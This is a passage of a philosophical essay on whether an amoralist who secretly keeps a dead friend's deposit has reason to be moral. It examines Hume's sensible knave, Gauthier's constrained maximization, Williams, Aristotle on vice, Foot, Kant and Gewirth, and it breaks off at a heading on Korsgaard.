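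George Gleig gave the sharpest example in the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* in 1797. His knave steals from the hoard of a worthless miser, makes himself comfortable for life, and hurts nobody. If he is generous, he can give some of the money to the poor, which the miser never did. Gleig's point is that a generous knave might have benevolent reasons to steal, and he could feel very good about the theft. This is harder for Hume than the case of the deposit, where the heirs need their money and a little humanity would give someone a reason to return it.

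Pigden reconstructs three arguments from these critics. One is that Hume's theory is false because it implies that it is rational to be a sensible knave, when it is not. This argument is valid, but anyone who agrees with Hume will deny that knavery is irrational. Another is that only religion can explain why knavery is irrational, which also assumes that it is. The third is that having no compelling answer to the knave would be a social disaster. Even if that were true, it wouldn't show that there is an answer.

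In their religious reply, Paley and Gleig also concede more to Hume than they may have noticed. Fear of hell gives the knave a motive only because he cares what happens to him. They change the facts of the case so that cheating is no longer in his interest, but he still decides by asking what serves his own ends.

Pigden argues that Jane Austen saw a further problem. Hume thinks the knave can profit only from secret crimes against property, because people who are unkind or ungrateful soon suffer for their bad reputation. Mr Elliot, in Austen's *Persuasion*, is ungrateful, greedy and deceitful without being technically unjust, and he does rather well. Charm, money and rank protect people from the consequences of many vices. A man who behaves decently to his equals can often exploit his inferiors without losing the good opinion of anyone who matters to him.

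Hume was not very worried, because he thought most people's hearts rebel against the knave's maxims. To deal with the rest, he thought a constitution should be designed as if everyone were a knave.

### Was Hume a Humean?

Gleig and Paley assumed that, on Hume's principles, the knave has no reason to be honest when dishonesty pays. Most modern readers have assumed the same, which is why philosophers speak of a "Humean" theory of reasons. Philosophers now dispute whether Hume held that theory. Mason (2005), in *Hume and Humeans on Practical Reason*, describes several philosophers, including Christine Korsgaard, Jean Hampton and Elijah Millgram, who think that Hume did not believe in practical reason. Korsgaard argues that a rational person takes the means to her ends because she sees that she *must*, whereas Hume recognizes only the necessity with which an effect follows its cause. He can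 therefore explain what makes people take the means to their ends, but he can't say that they ought to. If she is right, Hume thinks that the knave's choices, like the honest man's, are neither rational nor irrational.

Dorsey (2008), in *Hume's Internalism Reconsidered*, reads Hume in the opposite way. He points out that when Hume says passions can't be contrary to reason, "reason" means the faculty that discovers truths, so the claim doesn't imply that nothing counts in favor of having one passion rather than another. Similarly, the man who can't say why he hates pain can't explain this aversion any further, but it may still be justified.

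Dorsey finds a standard for criticizing passions in Hume's essay on taste, where Hume says that anyone who ranked the poet Ogilby with Milton would be as wrong as someone who thought a molehill as high as the peak of Tenerife. The authorities on taste are practiced people with delicate feelings who have compared many works and are free from prejudice. Hume also says that taste gives us our sense of virtue and vice and can become a motive to act, so Dorsey concludes that the same standard applies to our motives. On this view, the knave prefers trinkets to a good character because he has bad taste. He has a reason to be honest, and honesty is in his true interest, though nothing in him would lead him to see this.

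This reading makes good sense of some details. Hume says only that it would be hard to find an answer that satisfied the knave, and that justice "may often seem" to leave a man worse off. But the step from judging characters to having motives is weak. A person can know that Milton is the better poet and still choose to read a thriller, and the knave may likewise agree that the honest man's character is finer without wanting one like it. On Dorsey's reading, Hume would also be a reasons externalist, and would need to explain why good taste gives a reason to someone who neither has nor wants it. Dorsey appeals to the case of a man who won't give up a lollipop to save a continent from famine. Most people will agree that the man has an overwhelming reason to give it up. Reasons internalists must deny this if he is indifferent enough, so the example is an objection to their view whatever Hume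 thought.

### Gauthier's cooperators

David Gauthier tried to answer the knave without appealing to taste or conscience. In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), he assumes that a rational person tries to get as much as possible of whatever he wants and may care about no one else. He then argues that such a person does best by becoming someone who keeps fair agreements even when he would gain by breaking them.

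The argument starts from situations in which people who each pursue their own interests do worse than people who cooperate. In an example simplified from the blog *Hands and Cities*, you and a stranger each choose between two buttons. Pressing "take" gives you one day of happiness, and pressing "give" gives the other person three days. You each care only about your own happiness.

| | The other person gives | The other person takes |
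|---|---|---|
| You give | You get 3 | You get 0 |
| You take | You get 4 | You get 1 |

You get one more day by taking, whatever the other person does. The same is true for them, so you both take and get one day each, although you could have had three each if you had both given. Promising to give doesn't help, because each of you would still do better by breaking the promise.

Gauthier compares two dispositions. A straightforward maximizer always does what will pay best given what other people do. A constrained maximizer keeps to a fair joint plan if he expects to do better that way than he would if nobody cooperated, and otherwise acts like a straightforward maximizer. He isn't a sucker, because he won't cooperate with people he expects to cheat him. Mintoff (1993), in *Rational Intention, Rational Action*, sets out the calculation. Let *c* be what each person gets when both cooperate,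 *d* what each gets when neither does, and *p* the probability that the other person is a constrained maximizer. Suppose that people can see one another's dispositions. Then:

- A straightforward maximizer gets *d*, since nobody will cooperate with him.
- A constrained maximizer gets *pc* + (1 − *p*)*d* on average.

The second amount is larger whenever *c* is larger than *d* and there is any chance of meeting another constrained maximizer. With the buttons, *c* is 3 and *d* is 1. If half the people you meet are constrained maximizers, being one will get you 0.5 × 3 + 0.5 × 1 = 2 days on average, and being a straightforward maximizer will get you 1. So becoming a constrained maximizer is in a selfish person's interest.

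But the knave intends to hide his disposition. Suppose that constrained maximizers mistake him for one of themselves with probability *q*. When they do, he takes while they give, and he gets the highest payoff, *t*, which is 4 days here. His average is then *p*[*qt* + (1 − *q*)*d*] + (1 − *p*)*d*. This is more than a constrained maximizer gets if *q* is greater than (*c* − *d*)/(*t* − *d*), which is two-thirds here. Bad liars therefore do better by being honest, but Hume's knave is a good liar. A knave who fools nine cooperators out of ten averages 0.5 × 3.7 + 0.5 × 1 = 2.35 days, and one who fools them all averages 2.5.

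Gauthier knew that people can't read one another perfectly, and he offered a second argument that requires them to do it only fairly well. How well they need to do it depends on the payoffs, as with the buttons, so a large enough temptation or a good enough disguise will defeat that argument too. Franssen (1994) objects separately, in *Constrained maximization reconsidered*, that Gauthier's reasoning works at best for one person joining a population of simple rule-followers. If everyone is rational, they all choose dispositions at the same time, and nobody can treat *p* as fixed.

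It is also unclear what happens when two constrained maximizers meet. Each will cooperate if he expects the other to, but Mintoff points out that this does not settle whether either will. Richmond Campbell's solution is for each to look for some other property, such as being ready to return a favor when the other person has already done his part. Someone holding a deposit is in this position, since the friend who left it did his part by trusting him. Gauthier could say that the friend would never have left money with a man who was visibly disposed to keep it.

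That is a reason to have been trustworthy before the friend handed over the money. By the time the man has to decide, he already has the friend's trust. Gauthier thinks that if it is rational to have a disposition, it is rational to act on it, but this is doubtful. A shopkeeper might benefit from being so vengeful that no one dares to rob him. If someone robs him anyway, it hardly follows that he would be rational to ruin himself for revenge. In any case, the man with the deposit only seemed trustworthy, and this worked out well for him.

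The heirs matter in Gauthier's argument only as people the man might bargain with, and they have nothing to offer him. *Hands and Cities* concludes that Gauthier doesn't re-create conventional morality or the care for others that many people put at the center of it. Gauthier might accept this, since he wanted to find out how much morality could be built without such care. His method gives most people a reason to be reliable partners, but it gives the man no reason to return money to heirs who don't know he has it.

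### The gangster who loves his mother

In the chapter of *Morality* on the amoralist, Williams starts from affection for particular people rather than self-interest. He describes a figure from gangster films who is ruthless in general but cares about his mother, his child or his mistress. General moral considerations don't move this man, and he helps people only when he feels like it, which isn't often.

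According to Williams, the gangster helps his mother because he loves her, but the thought he acts on is *she needs help*, not *I love her and she needs help*. So he can already treat another person's need as something to respond to. Other people need help too, including people he doesn't like. If we could get him to really imagine their situation, he might begin to care about it. From there he might come to care about people who have been wronged, and acquire a rough idea of fairness. Williams doesn't claim that we could build all of morality this way, or that this is the only way into it, but he does think the gangster needs only to extend something he already has.

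This account explains better than Gauthier's how someone might actually change, because the gangster would end up caring about strangers for their own sake. But it doesn't show that he is inconsistent if he stays as he is, because his mother's need may move him only because he loves her, and he doesn't love the strangers. On the view of reasons that Williams later defended, the gangster already has a reason to help them if and only if imagining their situation would make him care.

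The man with the deposit had a friend, so perhaps he is more like the gangster than he seemed. This kind of appeal would not work on someone who cared about nobody. Williams thinks it would be idiotic to try to argue such a person into morality, and that this does not undermine morality.

Sympathy is also a better basis for kindness than for honesty. Suppose that the heirs are as rich as Gleig's miser and will never miss the money. However vividly the gangster imagines their situation, he will find them comfortable. They have been wronged but aren't suffering, so to be moved he would have to care about the wrong itself. Hume raised the same difficulty for kindness as a motive to repay, using the example of a miser who could make no use of the money he had lent.

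## Aristotle and the person of bad character

Hume looked for a passion that would make the knave honest, and conceded that some people might not have one. In the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle starts from the aim of living well, which he thinks everyone has. On his view, a bad person wants this as much as anybody but is wrong about what it involves.

### What everyone is after

Aristotle notes that we want many things only for the sake of something else. People make bridles for riding, and cavalry ride for victory. If every aim served a further aim, our desires would be empty, so he thinks there must be something we want for itself, though he allows that there may be more than one such thing. Nearly everyone calls it *eudaimonia*. This is usually translated as "happiness", but a person can be happy one day and unhappy the next, whereas eudaimonia belongs to a whole life. Williams (1985)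 therefore prefers "well-being" in *Ethics and the Limits of Philosophy*.

People agree on the word "happiness" but not on what happiness is. Some say pleasure, wealth or fame, and the same man may say health when he is ill and wealth when he is poor. Aristotle quickly dismisses wealth because it is useful only for getting other things. The man with the deposit wants the 10,000 to buy a car, and presumably he wants the car because he thinks it will improve his life. Aristotle would ask whether he is right.

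To find out what living well is, Aristotle asks what the function of a human being is:

1. If something has a function, its good lies in performing that function well. A harpist's function is to play the harp, and a good harpist plays it well.
2. Eyes, hands, carpenters and cobblers have functions, so a human being presumably has one too.
3. It can't be growth, because plants grow, or perception, because horses and cattle perceive. What is peculiar to human beings is a life of action guided by reason.
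4. A thing performs its function well when it does so with the excellence proper to it.
5. So the good for a human being is rational activity in accordance with excellence, over a full span of years.

The Greek word for excellence, *aretē*, is also the word for virtue, but this conclusion doesn't yet require honesty. A man can reason excellently about how to keep a dead friend's money. The first step is also doubtful, since playing well makes someone a good harpist but may do him no good. But Aristotle relies on more than this argument. He thinks human beings are naturally social, so a life that lacks nothing has to include family, friends and fellow citizens. He also thinks that a just person enjoys acting justly, and that someone who doesn't enjoy it isn't just.

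Aristotle is therefore not offering the man a reward for giving up the car. Gauthier tried to show that honesty serves whatever a person wants. Williams explains that Plato and Aristotle tried to describe human beings as beings whose good includes the ethical life, rather than taking a person's satisfactions as given and arguing that the ethical life produces them. If Aristotle is right, handing over the money is part of living well, even though the man would have to change before he could enjoy it.

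### Acting badly by choice

In Book III of the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle asks whether people wish for what is good or for what seems good to them. Both answers have problems. If we can wish only for what is good, then someone who chooses badly wasn't wishing for anything. If we wish for whatever seems good, then nothing is by nature the thing to wish for. Aristotle answers that the real good is the proper object of wishing, but each of us wishes for what seems good to us, and only a person of good character reliably recognizes the real good. The man with the deposit can therefore be wrong about his own ultimate aim, much as sweet food can taste bitter to a sick man.

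According to Book VII, *States of Character Other Than Virtue and Vice*, the weak-willed man acts against his own choice and is sorry afterwards, while the bad man acts on his choice and stands by it. Aristotle compares vice to a chronic disease, such as consumption, and weakness of will to epilepsy, which comes in attacks. He also compares the weak-willed man to a city that ignores its good laws, and the bad man to a city that keeps to its bad ones. We can't always tell the two men apart by what they do, which Aristotle illustrates with a joke that the Milesians aren't stupid but do the things that stupid people do.

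Aristotle's bad man has a faulty grasp of ends. Aristotle compares ends in action to hypotheses in mathematics, because our reasoning starts from them. Someone can reason faultlessly from a false hypothesis, and the bad man can likewise plan very well. Williams thinks this account is more realistic than Plato's in the *Republic*, which makes the bad man a compulsive addict.

Aristotle adds that vice is "unconscious of itself". This can be true even of the amoralist, who knows what morality demands. He can know that other people would call him unjust, and even agree that he is, without thinking that anything is wrong with his life. On Aristotle's view, the amoralist fails to see that something is.

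If the bad man can't see what is good, it may seem unfair to hold him responsible. In Book III, Aristotle considers the objection that perhaps nobody can help being bad, since everyone pursues what seems good to them, and what seems good depends on their character. He replies that we are partly responsible for our characters, because people become unjust by cheating, as athletes become fit by training, and only a senseless person doesn't know this. But an unjust man can't necessarily stop being unjust whenever he likes. A man who ruins his health by ignoring his doctor can't get well by wishing to, and someone who drops a stone down a hole can't get it back, even though it was up to him whether to drop it.

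This reply works better for adults than for children. Someone who grows up among thieves forms habits of cheating before he can know where they will lead. Aristotle concedes that we control the beginning of our character but don't notice its gradual progress, and elsewhere he insists on how much depends on upbringing. According to *Aristotle on the Voluntariness of Vice*, readers have long complained that these two parts of his ethics seem to contradict each other, and neither main interpretation of Book III removes the apparent contradiction. Williams thinks Aristotle shouldn't have held people responsible for their characters in the most basic respects. However, the bad man could be blameless for his character and still be mistaken about how to live.

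### Is the bad person unhappy?

In Book IX, *Friendship Continued*, Aristotle describes bad people as less contented than his earlier account suggests. He says they are at odds with themselves and "burdened with regret". They look for company because when they are alone they remember the terrible things they have done and expect to do more. When they hold back from something, one part of the soul is pained and another is pleased. They find nothing in themselves to love, and some of them kill themselves. Aristotle concludes that we should try as hard as we can to avoid becoming like this.

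This matters for the amoralist because a man tormented by his conscience has an obvious reason to change. But in Book VII Aristotle says that the bad man is not prone to regret, and is incurable for that reason.

Roochnik (2007), in *Aristotle's Account of the Vicious*, thinks the two books contradict each other and that we should forgive Aristotle for it. Decent people find a man without remorse chilling and hard to believe in, and they want him to suffer as his victims did. Roochnik compares this with the *Odyssey*, where the dead are shadows that feel nothing, yet Tantalus still suffers from thirst because we want the wicked punished. This may explain why someone would write both descriptions. But if Book IX expresses what we would like to be true of bad people, it is no evidence that they are unhappy, and Roochnik himself says we don't know whether the vicious man ever breaks down.

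Thomas Brickhouse reconciles the books by supposing that they describe the same man at different times. The man begins by pursuing pleasure methodically, perhaps by planning how to get rich, but indulging his appetites strengthens them until they wreck his plans and he regrets it. Roochnik objects that people who can't bear their own company don't seem merely to regret not having pursued vice more efficiently.

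Müller (2015) argues in *Aristotle on Vice* that the conflicted man is the only kind of bad man in the *Ethics*. This man has no worked-out idea of a good life and pursues whatever seems pleasant at the time. A coward may throw away his shield because at that moment nothing matters more to him than safety, then later risk his safety for an affair or a night's drinking. He regrets what he did only because it turned out painfully for him, not because of the harm he caused.

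Part of Müller's case depends on where "always" belongs in a sentence of Book VII. The intemperate person either *always thinks* that he should pursue the pleasure at hand, or thinks that he should *always pursue* it. Müller prefers the first translation, which doesn't credit the man with any general principle, and he thinks that nobody who reflected for a moment would adopt a principle as stupid as the one in the second. Solis, in *Curable and Incurable Vice in Aristotle* (2025), replies that Müller's account makes it hard to see why Aristotle says that such people act out of conviction, or why he compares them to a city that stands by its bad laws rather than to one whose laws change with its mood.

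Solis proposes that the books describe two kinds of bad people, those who regret what they have done and those who don't. He imagines Igor and Connor, who both grow up indulging themselves and come to think that a good life consists mainly of pleasure. Igor never meets anything that makes him doubt this. Connor comes to see some value in moderation while on vacation in a place where people disapprove of overindulgence. When he goes home he falls back into his old life, but the wish to be moderate never quite disappears. It no longer affects what he does, but his pleasures now leave him dissatisfied and he dreads being alone. Igor has no regrets and is incurable, while Connor is miserable but could still change. As further evidence, Solis cites Aristotle's advice to try to reform a friend who has turned out to be bad, if he isn't incurable.

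That advice shows that Aristotle thought some bad people could reform, but it is less clear that he had only those people in mind when he wrote about regret. He says in the same passage that thoroughly bad people don't even *seem* to have the marks of friendship with oneself. These marks include enjoying one's own company and wanting the same things with one's whole soul, and Igor seems to have both.

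None of these interpretations implies that the man with the deposit is unhappy. Like Igor, he has no regrets. If Müller is right, he would regret keeping the money only if it caused him trouble, and it doesn't. If Roochnik is right, we may merely be wishing that he were suffering. To show that the man is living badly, Aristotle's argument therefore has to rely on Aristotle's own account of living well rather than on how the man feels.

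### What argument can't do

At the end of Book X of the *Ethics*, Aristotle asks whether his lectures will make anyone good. If arguments were enough, he says, people who supplied them would earn enormous fees. But arguments encourage only young people who already love what is noble. Most people avoid wrongdoing because they fear punishment, not because they are ashamed of it, and they have no idea of what is noble because they have never tasted it. Habits must prepare the student's soul "like earth that is to nourish the seed". A person who lives by his emotions won't listen to an argument against doing so, and wouldn't understand it if he did.

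Aristotle had already explained why in Book I. We learn some truths before we learn the reasons for them. A child whose parents make her return what she borrows comes to see that keeping it is shabby, and later she can ask why. A philosopher can then help her, because she already has the facts that need explaining. Someone who sees nothing shabby about keeping what he borrows has nothing to explain. He can follow each step of an argument that begins "Since it is base to cheat the heirs", but he won't accept the premise, and Aristotle doesn't think more argument will convince him of it.

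An argument is sound if its premises are true and its conclusion follows from them, whoever is listening. So an argument that the man with the deposit is ruining his life could be sound even if it would never convince him, just as a patient who can't understand a diagnosis may still be ill. Williams says that Aristotle has an answer *for* each person but can't give it *to* each person.

Williams thinks philosophers often forget this when they ask what we could say to an amoralist. Callicles, in Plato's *Gorgias*, despises philosophy and hears Socrates out only to amuse himself. Robert Nozick imagined proving to an immoral man that his own beliefs commit him to behaving morally. The man replies that he would rather give up being consistent. Williams suggests asking instead what we should say *about* the amoralist, to people who already care about ethics and want to understand why.

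Aristotle's theory implies that those who disagree with it were too badly brought up to see that it is true, which makes their disagreement easy to dismiss. A cult could say the same about outsiders, so Aristotle's answer to the person of bad character is only as good as his evidence that this person is the one making the mistake.

### The difference between Hume and Aristotle

Hume and Aristotle both doubt that argument can make a callous person good, and both think that a virtuous person enjoys acting well. Both would expect the man with the deposit to keep the money, but they disagree about whether he has made any mistake.

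If the man has no humanity, or too little to outweigh his desire for the car, then on Hume's view he lacks something that most people have but has made no error. According to Aristotle, the man wants the car as part of living well, and he is wrong about what living well is. He already has the right aim, so he does not need a new one. His mistake is a little like that of Williams's man who wants a gin and tonic and reaches for petrol, thinking it is gin.

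But the man with the petrol would put the bottle down if someone told him what was in it. If we convinced the man with the deposit that Aristotle's "living well" includes being just, he might say that he had never wanted to live well in that sense. He wanted his life to go well by his own standards, with the car in it. Everyone may want to live well if that only means having the life one most wants, but wanting this doesn't commit anyone to justice. If living well means living as a human being should, it may include justice, but it is no longer obvious that everyone wants it. Aristotle needs the aim that everyone has to be the same as the aim that includes justice. Müller's interpretation makes this harder, since a man who has never formed any idea of a good life can hardly have formed a wrong one, though he keeps pursuing things that Aristotle thinks will not make his life good.

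How Aristotle's view affects the argument from the four claims depends on what sound deliberation can achieve. Williams counts working out what would make for an entertaining evening as deliberation, so working out what would make for a good life should count too. If the man could get the right answer by thinking, his own wish to live well would lead him to return the money, and the indifference claim would be false of him. But Aristotle says we deliberate about how to reach our ends, and that good habits, not arguments, give us the right opinion about the ends themselves. In that case sound deliberation would not help the man. An Aristotelian who says the heirs' need is still a reason for him, though he can't reach it by thinking, has rejected reasons internalism. John McDowell accepts this, and compares the change the man would need to a conversion.

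### Foot's first defense of justice

Philippa Foot tried to revive something like Aristotle's view in her article "Moral Beliefs" (1958). She argued that virtues have to benefit the people who have them. This is easy to see for courage and self-control, since nearly everyone has to face danger and resist temptation, whatever they want. Justice is harder, because it often seems to benefit other people at the just man's expense. Foot accepted that if justice wasn't good for the just man, moralists who recommended it to him as a virtue were committing a fraud.

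Foot replied to Thrasymachus by asking how the unjust man is supposed to live. If he cheats only when it benefits him, he must hide his attitude from others or be on guard against those who know about it. He can never be spontaneous, and the vigilance would be a heavy burden. He also can't treat people like household tools, because they notice how he treats them and respond to it. Foot thought injustice seems to benefit people more than justice only because they consider just acts one at a time. A just man may die because he refuses to let an innocent person take the blame for a crime. His justice has then brought him disaster, but he still had good reason to become just, as anyone does.

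This improves on Hume's warning that knaves usually get caught, because dishonesty burdens a man even if nobody finds him out. But the man with the deposit needs very little vigilance. He can be open about everything except the 10,000, and many people keep bigger secrets without much strain. Foot could say that nobody who is truly just would keep the money, and that it is best to be truly just. The man may answer that someone who is honest with the living but makes an exception for untraceable deposits gets nearly all the benefits of being just and keeps the money as well. Foot later gave up the claim that everyone has reason to be just, and for a time she thought that only people who cared about justice had such a reason.

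### Williams on human nature

Williams accepts that people can be mistaken about their own good, in the sense that their real interests differ from what they think they are. He imagines Susan, an adolescent who has just tried to kill herself. In three months everything will look different to her, but she doesn't believe this, or doesn't care. We act in her real interests if we keep her alive, and her failure to see this is a symptom of what is wrong with her.

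It isn't enough that Susan will agree later, since a victim of brainwashing also agrees later. Williams therefore adds that we may say a change is in someone's real interests if they fail to see this because of a general incapacity that the change removes. The incapacity must be more than an inability to appreciate this particular change, and it must be a lack of something we expect human beings to have in order to function. Despair like Susan's meets this condition because it stops her from seeing the value of almost anything, but not having joined the cult doesn't meet it.

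It is hard to find an incapacity of this kind in the man with the deposit. We could point to one if he were unable to trust anybody or enjoy anyone's company, but he had a friend, he holds down a job, and he plans for the future. The only thing he seems unable to see is that other people's claims matter, which is what the amoralist disputes.

Aristotle thought he could say more, because he believed that every kind of thing naturally tends toward its own perfection, which for human beings includes a life of civic virtue. Williams objects that even Aristotle doesn't explain how a bad upbringing defeats this tendency, or why virtue would still be in the interests of a man in whom it has been defeated. Barney, in *Becoming Bad*, finds at least the beginning of an explanation in Aristotle. She argues that bad people's reason endorses what they do, but only through rationalization and denial, which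 hide the right ends from them and keep their bad habits going. This seems true of most people who would keep the deposit, who would tell themselves that the heirs would only waste the money, or that their friend would have wanted them to have it. But someone who needs such excuses still feels the force of the obligation, whereas the man we have imagined admits that he ought to return the money and feels no need for an excuse.

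Modern science doesn't provide a replacement for Aristotle's idea of natural perfection. Williams points out that evolutionary biology studies how likely an individual is to leave offspring, not how well its life goes. Psychology is a better place to look, but psychologists would have to show that ethical people are better off, and do so without assuming that being ethical is part of being healthy. Measures such as freedom from inner conflict don't favor morality by themselves, because the best way to resolve some people's conflicts would be to make them more ruthless.

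Williams grants that many people are horrible *because* they are miserable. But some generous people are miserable because they have suppressed every impulse to assert themselves, and a few people are horrible and not miserable at all. Williams writes that these few are flourishing dangerously "by any ethological standard of the bright eye and the gleaming coat". He suspects that we exaggerate how many there are, and that they look finer at a distance, as a Renaissance grandee does compared with a modern gangster. Others are horrible and only moderately happy, but would be no happier if they were kinder, since they would lose their success and gain nothing they value. They may be more of a problem for Aristotle than the contented villains, because they are much more common.

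### Wolves, bees and a sleeping man

In *On Virtue Ethics* (1999), the Aristotelian philosopher Rosalind Hursthouse replies to this objection by comparing the virtues to a doctor's advice. Some people who smoke and never exercise live to ninety, and some who follow every rule die young. The advice is still good, because nothing else is more likely to keep a person healthy. Hursthouse thinks the virtues are similarly the only reliable bet for anyone who wants to flourish, so she isn't refuted by examples of bad people who flourish or good people who don't.

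Doctors have statistics, however, and it isn't clear what statistics could support the claim about virtue, because people disagree about what counts as flourishing. Hursthouse accepts this. A cynic and a virtuous person may agree about what happened to someone who was ruined by being honest, but the cynic will say the person should have expected it, while the virtuous person will call it terrible luck. Hursthouse isn't trying to convert the cynic, but she thinks decent people have good grounds, within their own outlook, for believing that virtue benefits those who have it, and that this belief is why they try to raise their children to be virtuous for the children's own sake.

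Williams would agree about the children. He says that even if some people are happier outside ethical life, they rarely become so by being "educated as outlaws", so we have every reason to teach children to be ethical. But the parents' reason to teach a child doesn't give the grown man a reason to return the money now, especially if he already has a sure way of keeping it. A doctor's advice also stops applying to someone when we learn enough about his case, and we have stipulated nearly everything about this man's.

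Foot's reply, in *Natural Goodness* (2001), is more radical, because she no longer claims that being just must benefit each person. She argues that the standards for a living thing come from the way its species lives. An oak needs deep roots, so one with shallow roots is defective. Wolves hunt in packs, so a wolf that eats its share without joining the hunt is defective, however well fed it is. Bees need stings, even though a bee that uses its sting may die. Human beings live by cooperation, which requires them to be able to rely on one another's promises when nobody is watching. A person who doesn't keep promises is therefore defective as a human being, in the way that the wolf is defective as a wolf.

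One of Foot's examples is very close to the deposit. The explorer Nikolai Miklouho-Maclay had promised a man who worked for him that he would never photograph him. When the man fell asleep, Maclay was tempted to take a picture, since the man would never have known, but he kept his promise. Nobody would have suffered if he had broken it, but Foot thinks he had a reason to keep it, because being trustworthy in such cases is part of being a good human being.

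The flourishing wrongdoer is no counterexample to Foot's view, any more than a fat, idle wolf shows that wolves don't need to hunt. But it is harder to say how human beings live than how wolves do. Free riders, raiders and slave owners have existed as long as farmers have, and some of them had many descendants. Foot could answer, as the philosopher Michael Thompson does, that "wolves hunt in packs" describes how wolves get what they need, and isn't a statistic or a claim about evolution. A description of how human beings get what they need might then include justice and leave out slavery. But to write that description, we have to decide which of the things people do belong to human life and which are failures at it, and someone who didn't already care about justice might decide differently. He might say that human beings are loyal to their own group and take what they can from everyone else.

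Even if Foot is right that the man is defective, he can ask why he should mind. Being a poor specimen of a human being might matter no more to him than being a poor dancer. Foot replies that his defect is in how he responds to reasons. She holds that prudence is part of practical rationality, so a man who doesn't care about his own future is reasoning badly, whether or not he wants to be prudent. She sees no ground for treating justice differently. If he asks for a reason to act on the reasons he has, she thinks there is nothing left for him to ask for.

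That is a good answer to someone who admits that the heirs' need is a reason for him to return the money. The man with the deposit doesn't admit it, and the comparison with prudence may not convince him that he should. An imprudent man will one day have to live without savings himself, and he will probably wish he had saved. If the man with the deposit is never sorry, only the heirs bear the consequences of his choice.

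## Whether agency itself commits a person to morality

Foot thinks the man with the deposit is a poor specimen of a human being, but he may not mind that. He still compares cars, makes plans and keeps the money for a reason, and some philosophers think that anyone who acts for reasons has already accepted something that leads to morality. If they are right, he is inconsistent when he keeps the money, whatever he thinks of the heirs or of a good human life.

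### Kant and the free will

Kant gave an argument of this kind in the third section of his *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785). Korsgaard (2024), in *How We Can Be Free*, reconstructs it roughly like this:

1. When we decide what to do, we have to regard ourselves as free, meaning at least that nothing outside our will settles the choice.
2. The will is a kind of cause, and causes operate according to laws, so a free will must have some law by which it decides.
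3. That law can't come from outside the will, or the will would not be free.
4. A law that depends on nothing else can demand only that our principles have the form of a law, so that they could hold for everyone.
5. So the law of a free will is the categorical imperative, which tells us to act only on principles that we could will as laws for everyone.

To explain step 1, Korsgaard asks us to imagine that a device in your brain determines everything you think today. You decide to work, realize the device made you decide this, and go shopping instead to defy it. Then you realize the device must have made you do that too. Trying to outguess it won't help you choose, so you have to decide as if you were free. Similarly, the man may believe that his upbringing made him callous, but he can't decide about the money by waiting to see what his upbringing makes him do.

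Kant wasn't satisfied with the argument because he thought it didn't explain how a principle with no desire behind it could move anyone. In the *Critique of Practical Reason* (1788) he said that the moral law neither has nor needs a proof of this sort. He called our awareness of the law a "fact of reason" and held that we learn from this awareness that we are free. His example is a man whose prince will hang him unless he gives false evidence against an honest person. The man may not dare to say that he would refuse, but he will admit that he could, and Kant thinks he knows this because he knows that he ought to refuse. This doesn't help much with an amoralist. The man with the deposit also knows that he could return the money and that he morally ought to, but he still wants to know why that should matter to him.

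Korsgaard argues that the rule that we must take the means to our ends comes from the nature of action, not from desire. Kant saw no mystery in such hypothetical requirements, because he thought that a desire for the end supplies the motive to take the means. Korsgaard thinks he should not have found categorical requirements more puzzling. A woman can want to be healthy without being committed to exercise. She has to exercise only if she has made health her aim, and then she has to do it even when she doesn't feel like it. On Korsgaard's view, to act is to make oneself the cause of something. The rule that we must act on principles of our own also comes from the nature of action, since otherwise the effects would not be *ours*. If Korsgaard is right, an amoralist who accepts the rule about means has no special ground for doubting the rule about principles.

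But a principle of one's own need not be a moral principle. Korsgaard says Kant still had to prove that the principles we should adopt are the ones we would accept as laws for anyone in our circumstances. The man's principle might be to do whatever serves his interests over his whole life, and he can follow it for decades without wanting anybody else to follow it.

### Gewirth's argument from action to rights

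Alan Gewirth, an American philosopher, tried to derive morality from action without a theory of free will. In *Reason and Morality* (1978) he asks what people must think about their own actions and what follows from that by logic. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Alan Gewirth (1912-2004)* gives the argument in the first person, because every agent is meant to be able to go through it:

1. I act for a purpose that I regard as good.
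2. Freedom and well-being are necessary for succeeding in any purpose, so they are necessary goods for me.
3. I must have freedom and well-being.
4. Other people should not interfere with my having them.
5. I have rights to freedom and well-being.
6. The fact that I am an agent with purposes is a sufficient ground for this claim.
7. All agents have rights to freedom and well-being.

"Good" in step 1 means only worth pursuing by the agent's own standards, so a burglar can think it good to get into a house. Freedom means controlling one's behavior by one's own informed choices. Well-being covers what people generally need to achieve their purposes, beginning with life, health and food. It also includes protection from theft and broken promises, which leave people less able to act, and things like education and income, which make them more able.

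The right in step 5 is only *prudential*, meaning that the agent claims it in his own interest. As Gewirth explains in *Can Utilitarianism Justify Any Moral Rights?*, it becomes moral only when the agent has to admit that other agents have the rights he claims for himself. If the argument works, the man with the deposit has to accept that the heirs have a right not to lose their money through his breach of trust, and he contradicts himself by keeping it. That would make him irrational, which is more than most replies to the amoralist try to show. The argument would show only that every consistent agent must believe the heirs have this right, not that they actually have it. Gewirth thinks this is enough, because a rational person ought to do whatever he must logically accept that he ought to do.

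Per Bauhn, who defends the argument, says it has two critical steps. Critics most often attack the step from needing something to having a right to it. Williams, in *Ethics and the Limits of Philosophy*, accepts that agents must want their freedom and must oppose people who would take it away. But we can oppose someone without believing that he has any reason to stop. A chess player needs her queen and tries to protect it, but she doesn't think her opponent ought to leave it alone. The nineteenth-century German egoist Max Stirner took this attitude to life in general. He wrote that a tiger that attacks him is in the right, and so is he when he strikes it down: "I defend against him not my right, but myself."

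Gewirth's defenders reply that an agent who won't say that others should leave him his freedom must accept that they may take it, and so that he may be left without it, which contradicts step 3. They can add that chess is a poor comparison, because a player who loses her queen can resign, but nobody can be so relaxed about losing what he needs to do anything at all. Beyleveld (1991) tested the published criticisms one by one against his own reconstruction of the argument, and contends that resistance to the argument comes from misunderstanding Gewirth's method.

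The reply depends on what "may" means. No agent with purposes can accept "they may take my freedom" if it means that he doesn't mind their taking it. But he can accept it, and still protect his freedom, if it means only that no reason or rule forbids them to take it. Williams thinks Gewirth has pictured the agent as a legislator, who permits whatever he doesn't forbid. Someone who isn't making rules for other people neither permits nor forbids anything. So the man with the deposit can say that he needs his freedom and will fight for it, and have no view about what anybody else should do.

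Extending the claim to everyone raises a similar problem. Suppose the man does claim a right, on the ground that his interest supports it. He must then admit that each heir's interest supports her claim just as well. But two people bidding for a painting can each admit that the other has an equally good reason to want it, and both can keep bidding. The heirs' rights would restrict what the man does only if his original claim rested on a reason that applied to other people whatever *their* interests were, and an amoralist never had to make such a claim.

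### Korsgaard on practical identity

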